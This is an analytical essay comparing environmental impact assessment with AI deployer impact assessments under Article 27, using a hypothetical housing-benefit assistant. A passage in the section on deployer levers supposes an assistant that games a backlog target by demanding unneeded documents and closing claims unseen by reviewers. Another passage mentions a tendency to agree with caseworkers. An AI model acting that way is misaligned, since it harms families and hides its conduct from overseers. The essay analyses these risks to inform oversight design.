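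Another of Morrison-Saunders's projects suggests that operating experience can make predictions more accurate. A plant that processed mineral sands began to smell of hydrogen sulphide soon after it opened, because its pollution control equipment worked worse than expected. When the owners proposed to double the plant's capacity two years later, they promised better equipment throughout and predicted lower emissions than before. That prediction held, apart from an occasional complaint. This is only one plant, but the second assessment had the benefit of two years' experience with the equipment.

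Deployer impact assessments have almost the same problem with untestable forecasts. Article 27 requires the agency to describe specific risks of harm, but not to give a rate or a date. The agency could write that the assistant "may occasionally produce inaccurate summaries", and no later event could prove it wrong. It could instead write that the assistant will state the wrong rent in fewer than 2% of claims with handwritten leases during the first six months. Somebody could check that forecast against a sample of files, and the agency would probably have to run a test to get the number.

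Misjudging the size of an effect would also matter. If the agency predicts that the assistant will wrongly mark 1% of the agency's 50,000 yearly claims as ineligible and the true rate is 2%, caseworkers will have 1,000 mistakes to catch instead of 500. Australian assessors' predictions were off by about a factor of two, even with established science to help them.

The finding that assessors rarely overlook a kind of harm applies only partly to AI deployments. It probably holds for harms that come from the purpose and the setting, which the agency understands about as well as a road engineer understands traffic. For faults in the model, the agency could write "wrong output" in its assessment and claim to have foreseen nearly everything. An auditor might agree, but a caseworker who read the entry still wouldn't know whether to look for invented rent figures, worse summaries of letters in Tigrinya,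 or a tendency to agree with the user.

Missed harms would also be harder to notice afterwards. Villagers know when their wells run dry, but a family that loses its support because of an invented rent figure may assume that the agency applied the rules correctly, and its file will look like thousands of others.

The agency can check its forecast sooner than any dam builder could. It handles about a thousand claims a week, so it could learn within a month whether the forecast was accurate, provided that someone compares the summaries with the leases and the vendor doesn't change the model in the meantime.

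## Did environmental assessments change what was decided and built?

Environmental assessments seldom changed whether a project went ahead. They more often changed its design, usually in small ways, and informed the conditions officials attached to permits. Most of this evidence comes from asking the people involved what difference the assessment made, so it is weaker than the evidence on accuracy.

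Specialists call an assessment procedurally effective if everyone followed the required steps, and substantively effective if it achieved its purpose. An official can check the steps from the file, but a researcher judging the outcome has to work out what the developer would have built without the assessment. *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) found that researchers had overwhelmingly studied procedure, although outcomes are the real test. It collects twelve studies, most of them European, that did look at decisions or designs.

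### What the people involved reported

For a 1997 paper, Chris Wood and Carys Jones studied 40 planning decisions in the UK and interviewed the planning officers, who recommend whether to approve a project. In 35% of cases, the officer said the environmental assessment had a substantial or considerable influence on the recommendation. Wood and Jones also asked whether the decision would have been different without the assessment. One officer (3%) thought it would have been reversed, and 47% thought the assessment had made no difference. The other 50% said the decision would have been the same but the assessment had helped in other ways, for example by providing information for permit conditions.

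These answers can all be true, since an official can give a report a lot of weight even if they would have reached the same conclusion without it. But some officers probably overstated the report's influence. When they described it as more than marginal, their own summary reports on the projects didn't reflect that.

In a 1994 Dutch government review of ten assessments, the results depended heavily on the method used. The reviewers found an effect in 20% of cases when they looked only at documents, in 40% when they also reconstructed what had happened, and in 60% when they relied on the views of the people involved. Either the participants overstated the assessments' influence or much of that influence went undocumented, and it isn't possible to tell which from the review.

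Effects on design were more common. In Wood and Jones's sample, developers modified 68% of the projects, and other British studies found changes in about half to two-thirds. Most changes were minor. In one set of British projects, 47% had minor changes and 11% had major ones. Developers mainly adjusted designs and added mitigation measures, and seldom reconsidered basics such as location. By contrast, a study of 18 assessments in the UK, Germany and Spain rated three-quarters of the British modifications as major, but different researchers did the grading in each country and may not have meant the same thing by "major".

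Barry Sadler's international survey, published in 1996, collected 324 questionnaires, over half of them from members of the assessment profession's own association. Among respondents, 69% thought assessments were very or moderately influential in decisions and 56% thought so for redesign, but they were less confident about results.

| How often does an assessment do this? (% of replies) | Always | Often | Sometimes | Seldom or never |
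|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help officials make better-informed decisions | 28 | 42 | 27 | 3 |
| Prevent damage that would otherwise have happened | 16 | 38 | 38 | 7 |
| Reduce impacts as far as is practical | 5 | 28 | 44 | 21 |
| Avoid irreversible changes | 3 | 15 | 50 | 29 |

People who work on assessments have a reason to believe in them, so the low figures in the last two rows are more informative than the high ones in the first. Even they said in only 18% of replies that assessments always or often avoided irreversible changes.

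The largest of the studies, by ten Heuvelhof and Nauta (1997), covered 100 Dutch projects through more than 600 telephone interviews. The assessment had a clear effect in 79% of cases. It changed people's opinions in 68% and the project's design in 52%. But when the researchers asked whether the benefits justified the time and cost, they found a large or reasonable net benefit in only 40% of cases, a small one in 30% and none in 30%.

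British officials also tended to give slightly more weight to other people's comments on a project than to the assessment report. Comments from major interest groups and local action groups influenced them most. Cashmore and colleagues suggest that officials may trust these groups more than a report the developer paid for. This is discouraging for the FRIA, because Article 27 makes outside consultation optional.

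### Effects that the surveys could miss

In Sadler's survey, 72% of respondents thought assessments were very or moderately influential in setting permit conditions, which supports a favourable reading of this record. Approval statistics don't show these conditions. A quarry that opens as planned but is barred from running lorries at night counts as an approval, even though the restriction makes a difference to its neighbours.

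Assessments may also deter bad projects before anyone proposes them. Cashmore and colleagues cite evidence that this happens but consider the effect extremely difficult to quantify. Suppose ten developers consider building on a marsh. Because they would have to publish an account of the damage, seven give up and three move their buildings to drier ground before applying. Planning officers asked about those three applications would say the assessment made no difference to the decision, although the requirement saved the marsh. Stronger deterrence leaves officials less to reverse, so Wood and Jones's 3% is compatible with either a strong or a weak deterrent effect.

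Nobody keeps a list of projects that developers never proposed. Researchers could interview developers about abandoned plans, but a company may drop a project because of interest rates, land prices and the prospect of an assessment together, and may not know which mattered most. Deterrence also isn't always a benefit. According to the Institute for Progress' *Breaking the NEPA Litigation Doom Loop*, uncertainty about lawsuits discourages American developers from proposing marginal projects. These projects, which barely make financial sense, could as easily be wind farms as polluting factories.

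Another possible benefit is slow change inside agencies. Serge Taylor argued this in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a book about the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. The agencies had to hire biologists and other environmental specialists to write the statements. Outside groups could criticize the statements and sue, which gave the specialists more influence over colleagues who mainly wanted to build dams or sell timber. Over time an agency might plan less harmful projects from the start, and the improvement would not be credited to any single assessment.

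The Dutch researchers found that environmental assessments had indirect effects, such as new expertise or changed values, in 65% of cases. In the UK, about 150 staff at the Environment Agency worked on other organisations' assessments, and 280 consultancies had relevant expertise. The staff numbers are stronger evidence that assessment became a profession than that it improved the environment. Cashmore and colleagues hypothesise that EIA contributes more in total than people usually assume.

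### The legal limit in the United States

The Supreme Court limited the legal force of environmental assessments in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), which lets an agency cause a harm it has properly studied. The case concerned a ski resort proposed for a national forest in Washington State. The Forest Service predicted that wood smoke from new homes in the valley would push air pollution above state limits unless the county acted. It listed measures the county could take, such as restricting wood stoves, and decided to issue a permit for the resort. An appeals court objected that the Service should have developed the mitigation measures first.

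The justices unanimously disagreed. The Service had to discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, but it didn't need a finished plan or any assurance that the county would carry one out. It could have approved the resort even if the valley had lost its entire mule deer herd. The Court still thought the procedure was almost certain to affect agencies' decisions. Other laws, such as the Endangered Species Act, can forbid the harm itself.

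The Supreme Court narrowed the courts' role further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah, after writing an assessment of more than 3,600 pages. A lower court cancelled the approval because the assessment hadn't fully analyzed the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It told judges to defer to agencies on how detailed an assessment should be and where it should stop, and held that a flawed assessment doesn't necessarily invalidate an approval unless there is reason to think a better one might have changed the agency's mind. It also complained that lawsuits had made projects slower and more expensive and had kept some from starting.

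The ruling also held that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it has no power to regulate. This would be a weak basis for a deployer to argue that the model's faults belong to the developer. An oil refinery in Louisiana is a separate project from a railway in Utah, but the language model is part of the assistant that the housing agency has chosen to use. Article 27 also covers the risks to the people affected, regardless of who caused the fault.

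Congress has since weakened the courts' remedies through the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026. According to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026), opponents must now sue within 150 days, only those who commented on the review may sue, and a court that finds a flaw can only send the review back for correction, no longer shut down the project. These limits should reduce the delays the justices complained about. They could also weaken the effect Taylor described, since an agency's specialists lose some of their influence if a poor statement no longer puts the project at risk.

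### What a deployer can change

Most of the visible benefit of EIA came from redesign and permit conditions. An engineer who learns that a planned road will flood a farm can move a drain, but the housing agency can't retrain the model if it learns that its assistant invents rent figures. It can ask the vendor for a fix, but then its mitigation depends on the vendor's actions, just as the Forest Service's mitigation depended on the county's.

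The agency has most influence over the vendor before it signs the contract. The British developers also tended to make their changes early: 31% of projects changed only before the statement came out, and 16% only afterwards. Cashmore and colleagues suspect that EIA has had limited influence largely because assessors produce a separate report instead of taking part in the decision as it develops. Article 27 sets the deadline for the assessment at first use, when the agency may already have paid for three years of the assistant and trained its staff.

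Without the vendor's help, the agency still has five main levers.

| Lever | At the housing agency | Against unreliable behavior | Against misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | Keep sorting claims by hand | Removes the model's errors, though caseworkers make their own | Removes the risk |
| Narrow the use | Exclude handwritten leases | Good if the agency knows where the errors cluster | Weak, because the cause may have nothing to do with the type of claim |
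| Limit permissions | Let the assistant read and summarize, but not send letters or close files | Stops errors from taking effect automatically | Good against harmful actions, weaker against misleading text |
| Add human review | A caseworker reads the file before refusing a claim | Good if caseworkers have time to read | Depends on whether the behavior shows up in the files they read |
| Stop | Switch the assistant off | Good if somebody is counting the errors | Late, if nobody recognizes the problem |

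For unreliable behavior, these measures could be enough in many cases. Suppose the assistant marks 10,000 of the agency's 50,000 yearly claims as ineligible, and 1,000 of those marks are wrong. If a full reading takes 20 minutes, checking all 10,000 takes about 3,300 hours, or a year's work for two full-time caseworkers. Reading all 50,000 claims would take ten caseworkers. If the two reviewers catch nine in ten errors, 100 families are still wrongly refused, a manageable number for the appeals desk. If the reviewers are too rushed to open the files and catch only one in ten, 900 families are wrongly refused.

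The benefit of narrowing the use depends much more on what the agency knows about the model. If handwritten leases make up a tenth of claims but cause half of the errors, excluding them prevents 500 wrong marks a year, compared with only 100 if the errors are spread evenly. An agency that doesn't know which claims cause the most errors is as likely to exclude the wrong ones as the right ones.

Misaligned behavior is harder to contain this way. Suppose the vendor lets the assistant write to applicants and gives it a target for clearing the backlog. The assistant could start asking for documents that the agency doesn't need and closing claims when people don't send them in time. The caseworkers who check refusals would never see these claims, because the assistant would have recorded them as incomplete rather than ineligible. Excluding handwritten leases wouldn't help. The manager with the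 power to switch the assistant off would see the backlog shrinking and have no obvious reason to do so.

Taking away the assistant's power to close files would prevent this, even if nobody at the agency had foreseen the problem. Short of declining the product, limiting permissions is the most useful protection against misaligned behavior, because it doesn't depend on a correct diagnosis. However, an assistant that only summarizes files saves less time than one that closes them, and the summaries can still be a problem. If the model tends to agree with a caseworker's suspicion of fraud, human review doesn't help much unless the caseworker reads the file before seeing what the model wrote, which takes away most of the time saved.

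Stopping is more practical for software than for a dam. The agency could switch the assistant off in an afternoon, but a thousand claims would still arrive every week. If it has let go of eight of the ten caseworkers who used to read them, it may keep a faulty assistant running for months while it hires replacements.

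## How did environmental assessments become boilerplate, and who shaped their findings?

Much of the visible benefit of environmental assessments came from mitigation, but assessors seldom gave evidence that the mitigation would work. In many countries, the company seeking the permit paid for the study, and some companies paid for the findings they wanted. Much of the weak text, however, came from heavy workloads and the habit of reusing wording that had passed review before.

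### Who pays for the study

The company proposing a mine or a dam, called the sponsor, usually hires the consultants who assess the project. The sponsor wants approval, and it often holds the only measurements from the site. A consultant who predicts serious harm may keep the sponsor from getting its permit and may not get the next contract.

This can bias a study without anyone lying. Suppose the noise from a planned quarry could plausibly reach anywhere from 50 to 60 decibels at the nearest house, and the legal limit is 55. One consultant could estimate 54 and another 57, and both could defend every assumption they made, but the sponsor will probably rehire the one who estimated 54.

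*Deciding over nature* (Williams and Dupuy, 2016), a U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre review of research on corruption in environmental assessment, lists Guatemala, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka, India and the Czech Republic as countries where mining companies hired the assessors. In Guatemala, the companies first paid the cost of the study and owed the consultant's wages on completion. They often paid the wages late or not at all, which gave them strong influence over the report's contents.

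Government agencies also assess their own plans, and their specialists sometimes record findings against those plans. In August 2026 the US Forest Service published a draft statement on removing limits on road-building and logging from 44.7 million acres of national forest. *USFS's own analysis shows Roadless Rule repeal would harm wildlife* (2026), a summary by the advocacy group Center for Western Priorities, reports that the draft predicted a higher risk of wildfires starting and only modest reductions in the material that fuels them. The Service included these findings in the draft but still preferred the plan.

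### How serious impacts became minor ones

A sponsor has more to gain from the significance finding than from any other step. The authority uses the finding to decide which harms to weigh against the project's benefits. In the United States, an agency that finds the effects insignificant can also write a shorter assessment instead of a full environmental impact statement.

*Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) examined how assessors made these findings in 68 recent statements from British Columbia, California, the Mexican state of Veracruz, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The projects varied a great deal, but assessors in every place found few significant impacts. The median was two per statement for the project's own effects and zero for its effects combined with those of other projects.

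In about a fifth of the statements, the assessors rated each impact twice, before and after mitigation. They proposed mitigation for 447 impacts in these statements that they had first rated significant. After taking the mitigation into account, they reclassified 425 of them as not significant.

Many of those changes may have been justified. If a factory's only serious effect is noise from one fan, a good silencer can solve the problem. But none of the 68 statements assessed both how effective its mitigation would be and how uncertain that effect was. If mitigation failed for one in ten of the 425 impacts, about 42 serious harms would remain that the statements had recorded as minor, nearly twice the 22 they reported as serious.

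Some of the promises were also hard to enforce. In a typical statement, between 5% and 11% of the measures were qualified by wording such as "where feasible" or "explore the possibility of". Many of the monitoring plans were only stated intentions to write one later. Singh and colleagues accept that permit conditions often supply the missing detail, but by then the assessor has already counted the harm as dealt with.

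Readers could rarely check the assessors' judgement. In 69% of the statements, the assessors did not clearly describe their criteria for calling an impact significant, and the rest often used vague ones, such as the "sensitivity" of the surroundings. About half applied a numerical threshold to some impacts. Every statement relied on professional judgement for most or all of its findings. Singh and colleagues accept that somebody has to judge how much harm is too much, but they object that a reader who disagreed could not find out where the reasoning went wrong.

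The mining statements show how the choice of time period can leave a harm out of an assessment. Mines can leak acidic water for decades or even centuries after they close. Of nine statements for mines with this risk, eight covered only a few years after closure, and one, from British Columbia, covered as long a period as research on acid drainage suggests is needed. All nine proposed ways to prevent or treat the acid, such as adding lime or capping the rock. These methods can work, but they are difficult to carry out at a real mine and tend to fail without upkeep. A forecast that covers only a few years can leave out who will maintain the site decades later.

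Singh and colleagues also offer a benign explanation for the low number of significant impacts. The process may stop the worst projects before anyone writes a statement, leaving only fairly harmless ones. This fits the argument that assessments deter bad projects, and it could account for the median of two. It is a weaker explanation for the 425 impacts that assessors had judged significant before mitigation. The benign explanation for those would be that the mitigation measures work, which is possible, but the statements don't contain evidence of it.

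At the time of the study, authorities had approved 78% of the projects and rejected 4%, with the rest undecided. Those rates could mean that the projects were mostly harmless or that the statements made them look that way.

### Copied and corrupt assessments

Other cases are harder to explain innocently. In India, expert committees were supposed to visit sites and confirm the data in assessments, but they rarely or never did. Some assessments contained false data, and others had text and figures copied from reports on unrelated projects. In Peru, mining companies reportedly slipped into the ministry with flash drives and helped officials edit the impact studies. In China, companies reportedly paid kickbacks to local environmental agencies for favourable recommendations. Williams and Dupuy took these cases from earlier research and a Human Rights Watch report.

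Researchers interviewed 16 people involved in environmental assessments in Albania. Several remembered when an assessment was a piece of paper that a company could buy within a month. Interviewees described more recent reports with passages pasted from old ones, missing data on water and wildlife, and foreign terms translated so badly that nobody could understand them. Some said local officials had invited only people friendly to a project to the public consultation, but others disagreed that the process was closed, noting that the authorities post assessments online.

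Until 2015, an Albanian expert could get a licence to carry out environmental assessments with a relevant diploma, a CV and a fee of about $75. The ministry can now withdraw the licence of anyone who submits three poor assessments in a row, but it seems to do so rarely, if ever. About 70% of proposed projects won approval. Williams and Dupuy say the lack of sanctions may be a sign of collusion, but they don't claim to have proved it.

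One man interviewed for the Washington Post's *A Hidden Cost of Corruption* described a similar pattern in Honduras. He said that developers could get a licence in a single day, that work typically started before the study was complete, and that the finished assessments "accommodate what the constructors want".

These reports show that corruption happens, but not how common it is, because researchers looked where they had reason to expect it and people who take bribes seldom answer surveys. They also don't show that the British or Canadian statements in Singh's sample came about in the same way.

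### Boilerplate without bad intent

Staff who write NEPA paperwork have good reason to work from a template, so much copied text probably has nothing to do with bribery. The law applies to more than 100,000 federal actions a year and is one of the most frequently litigated US environmental laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). Most of those actions do not need a full environmental impact statement.

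Fear of lawsuits also makes assessments longer. If a court cancels a permit because the agency ignored the effect of road salt on a stream, the agency's next statement will have a page on road salt. If that statement survives in court, the agency's lawyers will want the same page in the following one, even for a road in a desert. Readers then have one more page to get through before they reach a more relevant risk, such as harm to an aquifer, though nobody at the agency has tried to hide it. Britain has a milder form of the problem. A 2011 review by its professional institute found that scoping reports alone could run to over 100 pages.

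The errors in an assessment give some clue to their cause. Mistakes by a captured assessor favour the sponsor, whereas careless mistakes can go either way. One Albanian assessment listed a bird species that couldn't have been present at the site. Leaving out a bird that does live there would help a company that wants to build, but adding one doesn't, so the most likely cause is that somebody copied an old report without reading it. Similar copying is how oil companies' spill plans for the Gulf of Mexico came to mention walruses, which don't live there.

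The two causes can also combine. A sponsor who reads a draft will notice a template paragraph that exaggerates the harm and ask for a correction, but has no reason to question one that understates it. After a few rounds of review, even honestly written boilerplate will be biased towards approval.

Capture and overwork call for different remedies. Penalties and independent payment might discourage capture, but they would do little for an overworked official, who needs fewer reports to write or more time for each. Stricter courts could lead that official to write even longer reports.

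### Statements drafted with AI

AI has made boilerplate much easier to produce. In the presentation *Beyond the hype*, Schramm (2026), a consultant, told other environmental professionals that US agencies are already receiving AI-generated documents with invented citations, wrong references to regulations and generic text that could describe any site. She names no specific document.

*Phantom science* (Parsons, 2026) describes a government report behind a major project whose reference list was full of papers that did not exist. Most of the links worked but led to real papers on unrelated subjects. Every invented source supported the conclusion that the project would do no environmental damage. Because the errors all favor one conclusion, this looks worse than carelessness, although a language model will also produce one-sided references if someone simply asks it to support a conclusion. Parsons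 doesn't name the report, so nobody else can check it.

The better-documented cases come from outside environmental assessment. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a healthcare report for a Canadian provincial government in which Deloitte cited fake studies under real researchers' names. An earlier Deloitte report, on welfare in Australia, cited invented papers and a made-up quotation from a court. The firm said the errors did not affect its findings. If so, it relied little on the cited evidence to reach them.

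The US government is encouraging agencies to use AI in environmental reviews. A presidential memorandum told them to "make maximum use of technology" in these reviews, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*. The administration is also spending $14 million on AI permitting tools at three agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026). One federal platform, PermitAI, has tools for drafting sections of an environmental impact statement and processing public comments on it, according to the Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting*.

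The drafting tools can be useful. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) describes a test, run with OpenAI, in which AI agents wrote sections of impact statements for 102 cases drawn from real statements. The laboratory called the results promising but said the systems still needed human oversight. In South Africa, Cilliers et al. (2025) built a GPT-based tool to identify which regulated activities a project would involve and tested it on 20 real cases. They also stressed human oversight, since the tool improved over three versions but still struggled with large, complicated proposals.

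Specialists expect this oversight to become a large part of their job. *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment* (Bond and Dusík, 2025) surveyed 20 practitioners, many of them already interested in AI. The respondents expected assessors to move from writing routine text to checking it, with fewer openings for junior staff. They also thought AI could help understaffed authorities review reports faster and rely less on the sponsor's consultants. Some worried that authorities would trust the output too much or leave the review entirely to AI.

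AI could also expose weak impact statements. Schramm points out that current models can search an entire project record for contradictions and unsupported conclusions, which few opponents of a project could previously afford to do. Such a search would reveal that a fish ladder promised in chapter 3 is missing from the budget in chapter 9, but not whether fish will use the ladder.

### What reformers have tried

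The most direct remedy for capture would be to stop sponsors from choosing and paying their own assessors. Williams and Dupuy list this among their solutions, along with clear standards, published reports and regular audits, but they report no trial that measured its effect. Governments have more often left the sponsor in charge of the study and added a reviewer. The table draws on *Progressing quality control in environmental impact assessment beyond legislative compliance* by Bond, Fischer and Fothergill.

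| Reviewer | When it reviews the statement | What it can do about a poor one |
|---|---|---|
| IBAMA, Brazil's federal environmental agency | Before the decision | Ask for more information or withhold the licence |
| Environmental Protection Authority, Western Australia | Before the decision, after public review | Advise the minister, and the public can appeal against its advice |
| Netherlands Commission for Environmental Assessment | Before the decision | Make recommendations to the authority that decides |
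| UK EIA Quality Mark | After the consultancy has finished it | Require the consultancy to improve, or remove it from the scheme |

The Netherlands Commission has operated since the late 1980s. It is publicly funded, so it doesn't depend on satisfying a sponsor, but it can't block projects. The favourable Dutch telephone survey from the 1990s covered the whole Dutch system, so it doesn't show how much the Commission contributed.

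Since 2011, environmental consultancies have been able to buy a voluntary certificate called the UK Quality Mark. Its reviewers interview staff and examine one randomly chosen environmental statement from the consultancy's last two years, and a second if the first raises concerns. By 2016 it had 56 members, which produced at least a third of the country's assessments. Bond and colleagues found that members' statements complied with the law somewhat better and covered the main impacts somewhat more completely, but they found no clear improvement in members' understanding of whether their work influenced projects.

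The certificate may not have caused the improvements, because the share of British statements that reviewers judged satisfactory had already risen from 58% to 66% in the first half of the 1990s, before the certificate existed. The data also come from the institute that runs the scheme, earns fees from it and employed one of the three authors. Bond and colleagues acknowledge that these data are limited and can't show cause. The scheme's reviewers aren't specialists in every method, so they check whether a consultancy has justified its forecasts, not whether the forecasts are good. Since they see a statement only after the consultancy has finished it, they can't influence the project it describes.

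Public comments can arrive in time to affect the decision. Neighbours may know about a flood that a consultant missed on a two-day visit, and British planning officers took outsiders' comments seriously. But in the statements that Singh and colleagues read, sponsors had consulted business groups in 88% of cases, environmental groups in 70% and community organisations in only 51%. Most often, sponsors recorded local people's concerns without following up, or answered them at a meeting that gave people no further say.

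Indigenous groups seem to be more involved where the law strongly requires sponsors to consult them. Sponsors had consulted them for every statement from British Columbia and New Zealand, which have such laws, compared with 58% of all statements in the sample outside England and Wales. In five of the seven New Zealand statements, Maori teams decided which cultural values were at risk and assessed the impacts on them. These were the only statements in the sample in which outsiders clearly helped decide what counted as significant.

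Such duties can also disappear. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), a lawsuit filed that December, alleges that the US Department of the Interior eliminated the public's role in reviews of logging, drilling and mining on the land it manages. The court has to decide whether that is a fair description. The department has kept only a few of its assessment procedures in federal regulations and placed the others in a handbook.

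Courts have the strongest formal power over a bad statement, but they use it sparingly. Agencies won outright in 24 of the 32 substantive NEPA cases from 2025 listed by NAEP, the US association of environmental professionals. The federal energy regulator won all eight of its cases, while the Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, won three of seven. An agency wins by satisfying the judge about its procedure, which it can do with a forecast that later proves wrong. Even a loss may not affect the project. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that counted the ruling as a victory, reported that in November 2026 a court found the US Army Corps of Engineers had failed to follow key environmental laws when it approved a permit for gold dredging near Nome, Alaska, but didn't send the permit back.

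None of these remedies deals well with unproven mitigation. A judge can check whether the agency discussed the measure, and a certifier can check whether the consultancy described it clearly, but someone has to go back after construction to see whether it worked. A reviewer who specialises in fish ladders could at least ask how earlier ones performed.

### "Human oversight" as mitigation

Human oversight is an obvious measure for deployers of AI systems to cite when they reclassify a serious risk as minor. The housing agency could write in its FRIA that the assistant may wrongly mark claims as ineligible, that a family could lose its home as a result, and that the risk is high. It could then write that a caseworker reviews every claim marked ineligible, and rate the remaining risk as low. Article 27 doesn't require such ratings, but they are common in risk assessments, and the agency could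 reach the same conclusion in a sentence without them.

The agency has several reasons to stop there. It sponsors the project it is assessing, it has probably signed the contract already, the vendor holds most of the information about the system, and the phrase sounds responsible. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst has raised a similar worry about how much discretion firms have when they assess their own algorithms.

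The remaining risk may be low if the caseworkers have time to read the files and permission to overrule the assistant. The agency could test this by slipping 100 old claims with known wrong marks into the caseworkers' ordinary work and counting how many they correct. Correcting 90 would be evidence for the agency's low rating, while correcting only 10 would show that the risk is serious and the rating is wrong.

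Article 27 requires the agency to describe its oversight measures but not to show how many errors they catch, so both agencies could send the authority the same description.

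## What happened when the danger lay in a bought component? The Deepwater Horizon case

In 2010 BP was using a rig called the Deepwater Horizon to drill an exploratory well, Macondo, in almost 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April oil and gas rushed up the well, and the explosion killed eleven workers. The blowout preventer, a stack of valves and rams on the seabed, should have sealed the well, but its most important part failed. US regulators had accepted oil companies' written assurances about that part. Cameron, a manufacturer, had supplied the preventer to Transocean, the contractor that owned the rig and leased it to BP.

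In its 2011 report, President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling traced the blowout to a series of mistakes by BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the company that cemented the well, and warned against blaming any single error. The preventer didn't start the accident, but it was the last barrier, so the amount of oil that could escape depended heavily on whether it worked.

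### Four reviews, none of a big spill from this well

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that then regulated offshore drilling, had reviewed the environmental risks four times. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), describes the sequence of reviews in its *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies, Practices* (2010).

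1. In April 2007, MMS completed an environmental impact statement for its five-year national leasing programme.
2. In the same month it completed a second one for eleven lease sales in the Gulf.
3. In October 2007 it wrote a shorter assessment of Lease Sale 206, which included the Macondo site, and found no new significant impact.
4. In 2009 it exempted BP's plan for the well from further assessment, because the plan fell into a category that MMS had already judged harmless.

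US agencies call this tiering. A broad statement covers the general questions, and later documents refer back to it, which avoids a lot of repetition. Tiering also depends on somebody eventually studying the particular site. BP knew relatively little about this site's geology when it paid $34 million for the lease, according to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the Commission's report.

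Courts had allowed MMS to postpone studying very large spills. *The 2010 Oil Spill* (Alexander, 2011) describes an earlier case from Alaska in which opponents of a lease sale wanted the agency to consider a spill of more than 100,000 barrels. The appeals court said the agency could do that later, because better information would become available as companies surveyed their tracts and planned their wells. When BP planned its Macondo well in the Gulf, MMS relied on the lease-sale statement for the effects of a spill. Each step was defensible by itself, but the agency never studied what a very large spill from Macondo would do.

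The Council on Environmental Quality points out that the exemption dated from the 1980s, before deepwater drilling was widespread. The exemption didn't cover "relatively untested deepwater" or unusual technology, but MMS applied it anyway. MMS had some reason to do so, since companies had drilled thousands of deepwater wells in the Gulf by then and the law gave the agency only 30 days to decide on a plan. But it did write assessments for exploration plans outside the central and western Gulf.

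### How much oil the agency expected

| Source of the figure | Size of spill |
|---|---|
| MMS, national programme statement, 2007 | 1,500 barrels from a platform, or 4,600 from a pipeline |
| MMS, Gulf lease-sales statement, 2007 | 4,600 barrels, as the most likely size of a spill over 1,000 |
| BP, exploration plan, 2009 | At worst, 162,000 barrels a day |
| BP, regional response plan, 2009 | At worst, 250,000 barrels a day from an exploratory well |
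| What happened, 2010 | 4.9 million barrels in total, at 62,000 a day falling to 53,000 |

BP captured about 800,000 barrels of the oil, and about 4.1 million entered the Gulf. That is almost 900 times the 4,600-barrel spill that MMS had modelled, an amount the well leaked in under two hours at its early rate.

MMS had based its figures on past spills in US waters. Its spill probabilities therefore excluded Ixtoc I, a Mexican exploratory well that blew out in the same Gulf in 1979 and spilled about 3.5 million barrels. MMS officials did discuss Ixtoc I when they described harm to turtles and birds.

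The agency considered some large spills likely. According to the Council, its lease-sales statement gave a 69–86% chance of at least one spill of 1,000 barrels or more over 40 years. Alexander found a chance of over 99% for a spill above 10,000 barrels in the same document. The second figure probably covers more leases, because a spill above 10,000 barrels can't be more likely than one of at least 1,000 barrels from the same wells. But the agency modelled how the oil would spread only for a spill of 4,600 barrels.

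The agency already had the information for a much better forecast in its files. In 2000, its staff had estimated that stopping a deepwater blowout could take 60 to 120 days, because a second rig might have to drill a relief well. BP's worst case was 162,000 barrels a day. Multiplying the two gives 10 to 19 million barrels. This is two to four times the actual spill, partly because BP's daily figure was well above the actual flow, but it is still far closer than 4,600 barrels. A separate MMS office compared BP's worst case with BP's capacity to clean it up, but that worst-case figure never reached the environmental documents.

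### The plan with the walruses

BP's daily worst-case figures came with a 582-page regional plan for dealing with the oil. *The Christian Science Monitor* described the plan's errors in *BP's gulf oil spill response plan lists the walrus*. The plan listed walruses, sea otters, sea lions and seals among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife, though none of them lives anywhere near the Gulf. It also named a professor who had died in 2005 as a wildlife expert and gave wrong telephone numbers for several other experts.

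The federal government approved the plan. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a campaign group, argued in *Did Anyone Actually Read BP's Oil Spill Response Plan?* that no regulator could have read it seriously. The group inferred from the animals mentioned in the plan that parts of the text came from elsewhere, which is very likely but isn't an official finding. The opening pages of BP's *Regional Oil Spill Response Plan* (2009) carry the copyright of The Response Group, an outside firm, so BP had apparently bought at least part of its assessment as well as its safety equipment.

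More seriously, according to PEER, the plan contained nothing on how to cope with a deepwater blowout. Yet despite its walrus error, the plan was more realistic about how big a spill could be than the government's environmental reviews were, according to Legal Planet's *Another information gap in the Gulf* (2010).

### What the regulator knew about preventers

The most important part of the preventer was the blind shear ram. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) compares it to a massive pair of scissors. Its two blades slice through the drill pipe, pass each other and seal the well.

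Between 2001 and 2004, MMS received several reports that these rams might not work. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Supplemental Information Regarding Federal Regulation of Deepwater Drilling* (2010) lists them:

- In July 2001, a research institute recommended two blind shear rams on every deepwater preventer, so that one could fail.
- In December 2002, engineers described a "grim picture" of the chance that a ram would secure a well in an emergency.
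- In March 2003, the same firm raised doubts about the backup systems that were supposed to trigger the preventer.
- In September 2004, it concluded that some rigs in operation hadn't dealt with critical questions about whether their rams could cut the pipe.

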